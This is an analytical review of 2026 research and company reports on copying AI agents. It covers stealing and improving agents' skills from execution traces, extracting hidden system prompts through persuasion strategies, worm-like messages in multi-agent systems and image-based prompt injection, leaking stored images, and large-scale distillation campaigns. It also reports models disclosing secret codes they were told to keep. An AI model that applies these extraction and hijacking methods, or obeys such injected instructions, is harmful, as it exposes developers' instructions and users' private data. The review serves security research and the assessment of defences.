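None of this helps against an attacker who only submits ordinary work. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with an instruction not to use any skills, and compared the execution traces. On one spreadsheet task, an agent with one skill wrote formulas and recalculated them, while an agent with another skill calculated the answers first and entered plain numbers. Such differences show what the skill tells the agent to do. A language model then collected them and wrote a replacement skill.

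In 12 pairs of runs per skill, agents using the replacements had success rates that were on average 6.88 percentage points higher than when they worked without the skill. The attack requires that the attacker can see the agent's trace and that the agent obeys a request not to use its skills. A vendor could therefore block the attack by hiding the trace or by making the agent refuse that request.

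The attack in *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) needs only the agent's finished work. It forms several guesses about the hidden skill and chooses a task for which those guesses would lead to different results. Suppose a security agent reports an account after some number of failed logins between 1 and 1,000. An attacker can submit a case with 500 failed logins, see whether the agent reports it, and keep halving the remaining range until they find the limit, which takes about ten tasks. Real skills contain many such rules, so the attack reconstructs them file by file and tests each reconstruction on the attacker's own agents.

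Across seven skills, the reconstructions recovered between 35.8 and 86.8 per cent of the original skills' benefit, depending on the target's model. The abstract gives only the higher figure. Reconstructing a typical skill took 32 queries, and defences against direct requests were active throughout. Access to the full trace barely changed the best result, which was 87.0 per cent with the trace and 86.8 without it. *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar attack that builds a working clone and corrects it by comparing its answers with the target's.

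Tsai and colleagues also prove that no attacker can be sure of recovering a skill's exact files. Two skills that differ only in text that never affects the agent's work produce the same results, so an attacker can only guess which one is in use. Many different sets of network weights can likewise produce the same behaviour. However, a thief who wants a working skill does not need the exact original.

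### Copying a stronger agent by rewriting its skills

A stolen skill may be of little use to someone with a weaker model. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, measured this on 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms, checking citations, comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet and detecting gravitational waves. Their four target agents included Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. With their own skills, the targets passed an average of 76.10 per cent of the tests. A weaker agent running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, passed 21.13 per cent without skills and 30.64 per cent with the targets' original skills.

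Skills obtained by asking the targets gave exactly the same 30.64 per cent, and the targets again scored 76.10 per cent with them. Agents vary from run to run, so two separate sets of tests would almost certainly have given slightly different scores. The researchers had found that the extracted text closely matched the original, and they probably used one set of results for both.

Their attack, CapaTheft, improves the stolen skills without training any weights or changing the weaker agent's tools. The attacker picks one example of a task that the weaker agent fails and sends it to the target repeatedly until the target succeeds. The target's interface shows its tool calls and intermediate results, so the attacker can save the whole execution trace. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then does the analysis.

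The model first turns the target's trace into a general workflow (the workflow abstraction), replacing file names and particular values with placeholders and adding a check for each stage. Next, it compares several failed attempts by the weaker agent with the target's success. Some differences may be harmless, so the model looks for those that could explain the failure and prioritizes those that recur. Finally, it rewrites the relevant parts of the skills as more detailed instructions. The weaker agent then tries again, and the cycle can repeat up to five times without another query to the target.

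One task was to calculate how closely two economic series move together. The source table gave the year only beside the first quarter and left it blank for the other three. The target filled in the missing years, but the weaker agent assigned some figures to the wrong years. The original skill mentioned only cleaning the data. The rewritten skill contained instructions to carry each year forward until the next one appears, check that every year has four quarters, and confirm that the series line up before continuing.

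Lyu and colleagues tested the finished skills with two weaker models, Qwen and Gemma 4-31B, on 29 new versions of each task, running each version three times. Gemma's pass rate was 14.94 per cent without skills and 35.59 per cent with skills obtained by asking the targets.

| Target agent | Target (%) | Qwen after CapaTheft (%) | Gemma after CapaTheft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 75.82 | 75.16 | 78.29 |
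| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 80.44 | 72.80 | 70.77 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.51 | 80.16 | 83.72 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M3 | 69.61 | 71.94 | 73.91 |

Pass rates after the attack ranged from 70.77 to 83.72 per cent, and the weaker agent beat its target in five of the eight pairings. As in the radiology experiment, these results measure capability. A weaker agent that beats its target succeeds on some tasks that the target fails, and Lyu and colleagues did not measure how often the two made the same mistakes.

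Simply summarising the target's successful runs worked badly. Qwen scored at most 30.44 per cent with skills that an earlier method made directly from such runs, slightly less than with the authentic skills. It reached 34.96 per cent when the same method used Qwen's own runs.

In a smaller test, Lyu and colleagues also removed parts of CapaTheft one at a time. The test used five kinds of task, with Codex as the target and Qwen as the weaker agent.

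| Version | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.07 |
| Without workflow abstraction | 49.33 |
| Without comparison of successes and failures | 55.28 |
| Without structured rewriting | 39.20 |

In the last version, the auxiliary model still rewrote the skills, but freely instead of making specific local changes. How the attacker writes the instructions therefore matters at least as much as finding the right lesson in the trace. The skills also worked in other agents. On the same five tasks, Gemma scored 72.23 per cent with them, and Qwen scored 84.68 per cent in a different harness. The improved skills may simply be better instructions for any agent. Giving them back to the target would have tested this.

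### How much came from the target

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the weaker agent gained its ability from the contrast between the target's successes and its own failures. Their main evidence comes from five tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve reliably without skills.

| Agent and help available | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no skills | 28.29 |
| Qwen, no skills | 7.01 |
| Qwen, after GPT-5.6 Sol studied only its failures | 43.28 |
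| Qwen, after GPT-5.6 Sol also saw the target's success | 71.27 |

The target's example added 28 points, so the trace contained useful information. But Qwen had already gained 36 points without it, more than half of the total gain. Some of those 36 points may come from the stolen skills that CapaTheft starts with, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol's advice. The experiment cannot separate the two because it doesn't include Qwen with the unaltered skills on these five tasks. Two other auxiliary models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8 Max, gave similar final results of 70.45 and 73.52 per cent.

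Lyu and colleagues also left out a more important control, which is to test GPT-5.6 Sol with the stolen skills. They tested it only without skills, and it failed most of these tasks. An attacker who has stolen the skills could give them to GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it then succeeded, its own trace could replace the target's. The attacker would still have taken the skills, but would have learned how to carry them out from a different company's model. The results therefore show that a successful example helps, but not whether it has to come from the target.

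The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion, because the experiment included only tasks on which the target succeeded with its skills and the weaker agent failed with the same skills. This selection partly explains the large gap between 30.64 and 76.10 per cent. On a random set of tasks, stolen skills alone might work much better, leaving less for CapaTheft to add.

The 29 test versions were new, which rules out simple memorisation, but they stayed close to the example. In the task of comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet, for instance, the researchers changed the values, the order of the rows or the set of deleted employees. They excluded changes that would need a different workflow or new tools. The results therefore show that the weaker agent can repeat a procedure with different data, but give little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar task in the same profession.

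The reported resource use is low but hard to reconcile with the method. On average, each kind of task took one query to the target, 6.34 runs of the weaker agent, and $6.32 for the auxiliary model. By the paper's description, however, even one round of corrections takes at least 11 runs: one to confirm the initial failure, five to diagnose it, and five to test the new skills. The researchers may have counted runs differently. The query figure also reflects how they chose the tasks, since they kept only those the target could solve.

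A real attacker would also need to know when the target had succeeded. The experiment used an automatic checker for each task. An attacker could write one for a spreadsheet task with a known answer, but would have more trouble checking a legal analysis.

### Tests of defences against CapaTheft

Lyu and colleagues tested four defences on the five tasks from the component test. Three of the defences came from Wang and colleagues' work on protecting skills. The fourth removed details from the execution trace before the customer saw it.

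| Defence | Weaker agent's pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.07 |
| Screening requests for attempts to extract skills | 72.35 |
| Protective instructions inside the skills | 74.12 |
| Filtering replies that reveal skills | 70.84 |
| Removing details from traces | 68.21 |

The first three defences protect the skill's text, but CapaTheft can start from skills that the attacker found elsewhere and improve them using the target's ordinary work. Removing details from the trace lowered the pass rate by about 11 points, but the customer still received the finished files, and the attacker could still learn from the weaker agent's failures.

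These figures don't show how much information leaked through each defence, because the researchers did not test Qwen on these tasks without examples from the target. On a different set of five tasks, Qwen scored 43.28 per cent without them. A score of nearly 68 per cent on these tasks would mean that removing trace details blocked almost everything Qwen could learn from the target, while a score of only 40 per cent would mean that most of the useful information still got through.

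The ranking of the defences is also uncertain. Each pass rate comes from 435 runs, and the first two defences differ by less than two points. Chance could easily produce that difference even if the runs were independent, and the uncertainty is larger because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Hiding traces would also affect honest customers, who use them to check an agent's work for mistakes. Lyu and colleagues suggest showing most customers a summary of progress and reserving the detailed record for authorised audits, but they did not test this.

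### Agents that work on screens

None of these experiments copied a hosted agent that works by looking at screenshots and clicking. CheXagent reads images but takes no actions, and CapaTheft's targets worked mostly on documents, code and data. The 17 earlier extraction attacks that JudgeStealer lists all targeted classifiers or language models. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) came closest, with an experiment on six agents for the web, phones and desktop computers. It recovered hidden instructions, which belong to the software around the model, but did not train a surrogate on the agents' actions.

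A customer who saved every screenshot and click from a thousand 20-step tasks would have 20,000 training examples for such a surrogate. The surrogate would learn to predict the target's next action from the current screen and the user's request.

A surrogate that closely matches the target on single steps might still be a poor agent. Suppose it chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. It would complete a 20-step task only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). Agents can often recover from a wrong click, but the surrogate may not have learned how, because the target's successful runs contain few of the screens that appear after the surrogate's mistakes. An attacker could bring the target to those screens and record what it does next, but this would take more queries.

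CapaTheft suggests using fewer resources by writing down the target's procedure for a weaker surrogate agent to follow. That could help if the surrogate skips steps such as checking a date or confirming a booking. It would help less if the surrogate cannot tell two small icons apart or clicks beside the right button, because more detailed instructions do not make it see or click more accurately. Training on screenshots and clicks might correct those errors, but it would change the surrogate's weights, which CapaTheft deliberately avoids.

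## Tests of what hijacked and probed agents disclose

Copying an agent's behaviour takes many recorded tasks, but an outsider can sometimes get its hidden instructions with a single question. The model needs those instructions in its input to follow them, so it can also repeat them in its output. A user can probe for them through the agent's normal interface, and an attacker can use prompt injection to hijack the agent while it is working for someone else.

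A hijacker needs some way to receive the answer. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes a method in which the attacker creates a tool that appears to need information from the agent's context, with a name and description that make it look necessary for the agent's work. An agent that calls the tool sends this information to the tool's operator.

The evidence is stronger for some kinds of hidden material than for others:

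| Hidden material | Probing by a user | Hijacking through content |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Shown on hundreds of models | Shown on six agents that operate screens |
| Tool descriptions | Partly recovered from multi-agent systems | Exposed where the system prompt contains them |
| Skills | Shown on coding agents | Possible if the agent can open the files |
| Stored documents | Shown on image-retrieval systems | Shown on assistants for Slack and GitHub |
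| Arrangement of several agents | Shown on built and hosted systems | Little tested |

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists the Slack and GitHub cases among earlier incidents. A message in a public Slack channel made Slack's assistant leak data from private channels through a link, and a planted GitHub issue made a coding assistant publish data from a private repository. Both leaks exposed users' data, while the other items in the table belong to the software around the model.

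### An agent that looks for hidden instructions

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) began by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and it complied. Its subagents, which are helpers with their own instructions, refused at first but disclosed their prompts after the researchers told Claude Code to persuade them. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens and showed how Anthropic divides work among the agents. For example, the subagent that explores files is told never to create, change or delete any.

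The researchers then built an agent to do the persuading. It chooses from 28 strategies they wrote in advance, half of which use more than one message. Some ask for the instructions in an unusual format, some claim authority, and some begin with a small request and work up to a larger one. Before each attempt, the agent gives every strategy a score of r + √2 × √(ln N ÷ n), where r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times it has been tried, and N is the total number of attempts across all strategies.

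The second term raises the scores of strategies that the agent has hardly tried. Suppose that after ten attempts, one strategy has worked three times out of five and another has failed on its only try. Their scores are 1.56 and 2.15, so the agent tries the second one again.

The agent had up to 20 attempts at each of 41 models, which it reached through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Zheng and colleagues report that it succeeded on all 41, and that a single request to reflect on their instructions was enough for 33 of them. Only 12 of the 41 have closed weights, although the paper calls the models commercial. The closed models took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation, compared with 2.4 for the 23 open models and 1.3 for six community-made variants.

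In a test with a known prompt and three attempts per model, an older, fixed collection of requests recovered a closer match to the original than the exploring agent did on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash. The two methods tied on Claude Sonnet 4, and the exploring agent did slightly better on GPT-4o.

### What counts as a disclosure

The 100 per cent success rate depends on how the researchers defined success. They had no originals for most of the models, so they checked whether each model's answers agreed with one another. They converted the answers into vectors and measured how closely these pointed in the same direction, where 1 is the same direction. Each model's score averages the agreement between repeated uses of one strategy and the agreement between different strategies. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.7 as a success. With a threshold of 0.8, 73 per cent of the models would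 have passed, and with 0.85, 46 per cent.

Agreement is weak evidence of a leak. Developers who call a model through an API normally supply the system prompt themselves, so many of the 41 models may have had no hidden text to disclose. A model can still describe itself as helpful, harmless and honest because it was trained to, and it will do so consistently. The paper's worked example compares two general descriptions of this kind, which score 0.891. The records are also inconsistent, since the detailed results give both kinds of agreement for every model, but according to the caption the researchers recorded the first kind for only two.

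The researchers themselves graded the answers more modestly. Only Grok gave its actual text. Another 29 per cent of the models gave detailed rules, and 68 per cent gave only a basic identity and generic guidelines.

The evidence is much better where the extracted prompt can be compared with an original. The agent's version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. Its version of a Claude Code subagent's prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to text that other people had recovered from the program's files. For two coding assistants with public source code, the similarity was 0.87 (Google's Gemini CLI) and 0.67 (OpenAI's Codex CLI).

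Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each model a system prompt that contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code, and only an exact match counted as success. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so a model had almost no chance of guessing the right one.

The researchers got the code from 296 of 363 models on OpenRouter. Of the rest, 17 were unavailable or unsuitable, so the attack worked on 86 per cent of the models that could answer. Most of the successful attacks involved a language other than English, usually French. This doesn't prove that French works best, because the researchers removed each model from the queue after its first leak, so techniques they tried early had more easy targets.

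A capture shows that a model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once, but not how often this happens or whether the model would also disclose a code labelled as a bank password. Another technique might work on the 50 models that didn't disclose their codes.

### Long prompts and hidden replies

Recovering a whole prompt is harder than getting one short code. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* tested whole-prompt recovery with 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, all on GPT-4o. The simplest prompts gave the model a persona in about 100 tokens. The next three levels added output formats, tools, multi-step logic and then protective instructions, reaching about 600 tokens. The fifth level used prompts from real services, some with 4,000 tokens or more.

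An existing attack recovered less at each level. It also did worse when the researchers returned only the model's final answer and hid its reasoning and tool calls, as many products do. Their own attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains and asks about one part at a time, using each answer to choose the next question.

The researchers also found that common measures of success can be misleading. In one example, the true prompt tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify meetings and write a summary. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, gives 84 out of 100 to a false version that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks, but 27 to a correct paraphrase. So the researchers also counted how many of the prompt's important terms, such as tool names and rules, appeared in the extracted text.

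By that measure, ExtraHerO recovered an average of 31 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a simple direct request. This measure has its own weakness, because it doesn't penalise additions. In one example, ExtraHerO scored 100 per cent on a stock-control bot's prompt. It recovered the rule for reordering when stock falls below ten units, but it also added duties, such as regulatory compliance, that aren't in the original.

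These lower scores are compatible with the high success rates in the other two studies. Serpa and colleagues needed a model to fail only once, and Zheng and colleagues accepted a consistent description, while ExtraHerO had to reconstruct many separate parts. If a prompt has 50 rules and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of recovering each one, the attacker will recover 45 on average, enough for a useful copy, but has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of recovering all 50. The ExtraHerO study also used a single model from 2024, so its scores may not carry over to newer ones.

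The researchers then tried ExtraHerO in a hijacking test on six GPT-4o-based agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. The agents read visible text on a web page and typed their answers into the page.

| Agent | Platform | Similarity to the prompt (%) | Important terms recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82 | 77 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 83 | 33 |
| Browser Use | Web | 86 | 27 |
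| SeeAct | Web | 78 | 4 |
| Agent-S | Desktop | 87 | 35 |
| UFO | Desktop | 79 | 17 |

Similarity was high for all six agents, but the attack missed more than half of the important terms for most of them. A direct request recovered none of these terms from any agent, yet still scored between 53 and 63 per cent on similarity. ExtraHerO also needs an agent to keep answering new questions, but an agent visiting a real website may read one page and leave.

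The study reports that an extracted prompt makes later attacks much more effective. A prompt injection on the chatbot worked 13 per cent of the time without an extracted prompt and 77 per cent of the time with the one ExtraHerO recovered. But the researchers also changed the wording of the injection. Even with text from an extraction method that had recovered almost none of the important terms, the injection worked 41 per cent of the time, so much of the improvement probably came from the new wording.

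### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

Zheng and colleagues tested two defences on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, using prompts they had written for the test. The first defence, one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, lowered the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts by 6.0 per cent, from 0.719 to 0.676, although similarity rose slightly on Claude. The second, an instruction of about 2,500 characters, described the known types of attack and gave the model a standard refusal. It lowered the average to 0.587, 18.4 per cent less than with no defence.

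That percentage probably understates the protection, because an attacker who learned nothing would still score above zero. The prompts in this test consisted largely of general principles that almost any assistant would describe. If a generic description scored 0.5, the defence cut the attack's gain above that level from 0.219 to 0.087, or by 60 per cent. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the score of a generic description, so the real figure is unknown.

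In ExtraHerO's results, an instruction to ignore requests for the prompt looks like a weak defence by one measure and a fairly strong one by another. It lowered similarity only from 81 to 73 per cent, but it cut the share of important terms recovered from 50 to 15 per cent. ExtraHerO was not designed to get past this defence, so an adapted version might recover more.

The longer instruction in *Just Ask* has a similar limitation, because it described the same strategies the attacking agent used. Some models may also apply the instruction too broadly and refuse honest questions about what a product can do. Serpa and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of system prompts and using ordinary software outside the model to enforce important limits.

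### Systems of several agents

Some products pass a task through several agents, each with its own instructions. The user writes to the first agent and sees only what the last one returns. *MASLeak* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) gets around this with a message that spreads like a computer worm. The message makes the first agent write out its instructions in a form that resembles normal work, then pass them to the next agent along with the message itself. The final output contains material from the whole chain. The attacker repeats this with different messages and keeps the details that are consistent across the results.

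The researchers built 810 systems of three to six agents each, for software, finance and medicine, and ran them on four models. They also attacked ten public examples from CrewAI, a toolkit for building such systems, and ten applications on Coze, a commercial hosting platform. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and each range spans the results from the four models.

| What the attack recovered | 810 built systems | CrewAI | Coze |
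|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, by meaning | 0.72–0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| System prompts, exact text | 0.52–0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Tools | 0.35–0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Number of agents | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Connections between agents | 0.87–0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The abstract gives an attack success rate of 87 per cent for system prompts and task instructions. That figure matches the average similarity for GPT-4o, the model that leaked the most, and isn't the share of attacks that worked. The average similarity across all four models is about 79 per cent.

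As a control, Wang and colleagues had a language model guess the design from a description of the system's purpose. The guesses scored 0.21 for system prompts, 0.37 for the number of agents and 0.43 for their connections. In the same comparison, the attack scored 0.76, 0.96 and 0.90, so it extracted information that a guess would miss. The tool scores are less impressive because the attack matched each answer to the closest entry in a list of known public tools, so it could not have reconstructed a company's private tool.

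For ethical reasons, the researchers recruited experts to build the ten Coze applications instead of attacking existing ones, so these results don't show how well other companies' products resist the attack. The experts modelled the applications on popular Coze products and did not know how the attack worked. The attack failed almost completely on one of the CrewAI examples, a screenplay writer.

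The attack took an average of 8.7 queries. The researchers rebuilt the systems from what they had extracted, and the copies' outputs were about 93 per cent similar to the originals'. Some of that similarity would have arisen anyway, because both versions answered the same requests.

Protecting every agent with warnings or similar measures lowered the overall extraction score from 0.74 to between 0.45 and 0.50. Protecting only the first agent worked less well, but full protection made responses take 2.1 times as long. One detection method caught 27 per cent of attacks while flagging about 5 per cent of harmless messages.

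Agents can also summarise long messages before passing them on. With summarising, the attack recovered 43 per cent of task instructions word for word, down from 73 per cent. The attack is vulnerable to such losses because it has to work at every step.

### Hijacking through images

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, tested an agent that writes recipes from photographs of ingredients and another that writes poems about pictures of landscapes. The attacker tried to make them do an unrelated task, such as correcting a text or judging whether a sentence was positive. Each agent ran on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision.

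The CrossInject attack changes three inputs at once. It puts a plain instruction in a document or web page and adds text to the user's request. It also alters the picture slightly, so that a vision encoder represents it more like an image of the attacker's task. The researchers calculated these changes on open CLIP and SigLIP encoders, without access to the target's encoder.

CrossInject's combined attack worked between 8 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the agent, model and task. Leaving the picture unaltered lowered its success rate by 6 to 28 percentage points. The plain instruction in the document or web page worked 5 to 76 per cent of the time by itself. An older method that hid the instruction only in the picture's pixels never worked.

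Neither defence the researchers tried helped much. Blurring the picture lowered attack success by an average of 2.8 points, and reminding the agent of its role lowered it by 6.7.

The attacker must be able to edit the user's own request, which a website owner couldn't do. An agent that abandons a recipe to judge a sentence might also reveal its system prompt, but this experiment didn't include any extraction attempts. The tests of the six screen agents provide better evidence of disclosure, and the attacker in those tests used readable text. Image-scaling attacks also depend on text that becomes readable to the model.

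### Copying stored documents

Many agents can search a private collection. In an image retrieval system, an encoder turns each stored image into a vector. When a user submits a picture, the system finds the stored image whose vector is closest to the picture's and gives it to the model along with the request. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) attacked systems of this kind that answer with a picture, such as a medical assistant that shows a comparable scan.

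The attacker writes a faint instruction across the submitted picture, telling the model to reproduce whatever the system has retrieved. The text request is harmless. To reach new parts of the collection, the attacker makes each submitted picture by blending one of their own images with one that the system has already leaked. The blend's vector lies roughly between those of the two originals, so the system often retrieves an image it hasn't returned before. The attacker favours leaked images that have led to new ones and gradually drops those that produce repeats.

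The researchers built three systems from public collections and sent 2,500 queries to each. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as the model:

| Collection | Stored images | Images retrieved | Copied, by matching features | Copied, by matching pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 79,793 | 909 | 593 | 264 |
| Scanned documents | 10,537 | 1,043 | 566 | 318 |
| General web pictures | 14,154 | 631 | 416 | 98 |

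The attack therefore reached between 1 and 10 per cent of each collection. Queries without blending would have retrieved only 187 to 354 different images. The true number of copies probably lies between the figures in the last two columns. Comparing features, such as corners and edges, wrongly flagged 5 to 13 per cent of unrelated pairs as copies, while comparing pixels missed some copies that a person would consider identical. Lumina, an open model, retrieved a similar number of images but copied them less accurately, and the text in its copies of documents was often illegible.

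Some of the apparent copies may come from the image the attacker submitted. Gemini's outputs matched 593 retrieved radiology images and 546 submitted ones. An output may match both, because the system retrieves images that resemble the submission.

Jica and colleagues also compared the faint writing with an ordinary text instruction. Over 500 queries to each system, the writing produced 585 different copies in total and the text instruction 607. A filter that checks only the typed request would therefore offer little protection. But the researchers used systems without filters and did not test whether a detector would notice the writing. They suggest reading any text in submitted pictures and blocking outputs that closely match a stored image. Blocking those outputs would also stop legitimate answers from a system meant to show stored images.

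The attacker also had to know the subject of the collection to choose suitable pictures. If the system answered in words instead of pictures, this attack would produce at most descriptions of the stored images.

### What a leaked prompt says about the model

None of these attacks recovered any of a model's weights, and a leaked prompt usually reveals little about which model is running. In *MASLeak*, Wang and colleagues ran the same 810 designs on four different models, so the design alone could not identify the model. Conversely, the six screen agents had different system prompts but all used GPT-4o. Some prompts name a model, but the name may be false or out of date.

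Prompts reveal more about the limits a developer has set than about what the model can do. Claude Code's prompts specify which subagent may change files and how to treat risky commands, but the model may be able to do far more than these rules allow. A ban on deleting files does not show that the model cannot delete them, or that the harness enforces the ban.

Models also misidentified themselves in *Just Ask*, where 11 of the 41 named the wrong developer at least once. Six of these never gave the right one, and three corrected themselves when the researchers pointed out which service they were using. Microsoft's Phi-4 usually identified itself correctly but said it was an OpenAI model when the questioner claimed authority. StepFun's Step3 named DeepSeek under three questioning strategies, OpenAI under one, and its real developer under another.

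Answers that named the most famous developers were the least informative. The sample contained three OpenAI models, but five models from other developers claimed at some point to come from OpenAI. Even if all three OpenAI models identified themselves correctly, the answer "OpenAI" was right for only three of the eight models that gave it. On the same assumption, "Anthropic" was right for one in five. These proportions would be higher for a typical commercial product, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are much more widely used than most of the others in the sample.

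If these errors come from training on other models' outputs, as Zheng and colleagues believe, a wrong answer may be a clue to a model's history. *Just Ask* lists Step3's architecture as DeepSeek, so Step3's answer may reflect more than training on another model's outputs. A correct answer can be just as hard to interpret, since the model may only be repeating a name from its system prompt.

### Checking a prompt without the original

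Agreement between answers is more convincing when the details are specific. When two separate conversations produce the same odd parameter name or version number, the match is much harder to explain by chance than a shared promise of honesty, which proves little. A model can still invent the same detail twice, especially if the tester suggests it in the question. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between their agreement score and the true similarity, but they measured it in conversations with models that had a known prompt, so the result doesn't show that the score can be used to identify a model with no prompt.

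A better check is to ask the same model the same questions through its API with an empty system prompt. Anything in both sets of answers probably comes from the model's training, while the rest of the product's answers are more likely to come from its hidden instructions. *Just Ask* doesn't report this comparison for its 41 models. The tester also has to know which model the product uses, and the product's prompt may not reveal that.

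A tester can also check whether the extracted rules predict what the product does. If the stock-control bot reorders when stock falls below ten units, it should consider an order at nine units but not at eleven. An invented rule would rarely have the right threshold. This test can confirm a rule but not its wording. Some products include their prompts in files on the user's computer, as Claude Code did, and a tester can then compare the extracted text with the original.

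## Company and government reports of large-scale copying

Companies that sell access to their models report copying campaigns that used millions of queries, far more than the few dozen that attackers used to rebuild an agent's skills in the laboratory. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and relies on logs that outsiders cannot inspect.

### The accusations of February 2026

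In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
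| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Of the three campaigns, Anthropic links only Moonshot's to agents that operate screens. Anthropic does not break down that campaign's 3.4 million exchanges, so the number that included screenshots is unknown.

The totals average about 670 exchanges per account. An agent that makes 20 requests per task would reach that number in 34 tasks, so a single account may not look unusual. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

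Anthropic linked the accounts to companies using internet addresses, payment and timing patterns, and metadata (the information that accompanies a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such matches would be strong evidence if outsiders could check them, but Anthropic did not publish the metadata.

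The case against MiniMax rests partly on timing. The traffic matched the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The switch is weak evidence by itself, because honest customers also move quickly to new models.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to Congress that month. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek wrote programs to collect answers and sent its queries through third-party services that hid their origin. OpenAI also reported that Chinese actors were trying to recreate the whole process of training a model, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

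### Seven companies by September

Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The daily averages below are calculated as if each campaign ran for the whole period given.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
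| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | – |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | – |

The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. This doesn't show that copying grew twelvefold, because the two reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns.

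Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. Every request included the same instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Anthropic says that Alibaba trained three generations of its Qwen models on the results.

Exchanges can serve purposes other than providing training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed Claude's answers off as their own models'. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. A company might do this just to give its customers better answers, although Anthropic found that Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean up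 reasoning it had already collected.

The forwarding also exposed users' data. One DeepSeek customer's requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic described this after examining the forwarded requests, which means an American company read the work of people who thought they were using a Chinese model.

One company, which Anthropic does not name, sent over 12,000 requests that each tried a different way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. It then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Few ordinary customers would have a reason to run such a test, so it is evidence of intent to copy the model.

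The September report lists agentic abilities, tool use, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning as targets, but not computer use or image understanding. Tool-use data could still help someone build a screen agent, because Claude clicks by making tool calls, but it would not teach a model to find a small button in a screenshot.

### Transcripts bought from other people

SenseTime trained on other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, those people had used Claude through intermediaries, such as outside apps and routing services, which recorded and sold the conversations. MiniMax allegedly set up its own intermediary through a shell company that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect training data. This is plausible, because a Chinese model company would otherwise have little reason to leave out its own models,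 but it is still an inference.

A provider can do little about this kind of copying because the requests come from real users doing real work, so they lack the repetition that exposed the February campaigns. The intermediary saves answers it was supposed to deliver, and the provider sees no traffic when they are later sold. Even if the provider finds and bans the intermediary, the buyers keep the transcripts they already have.

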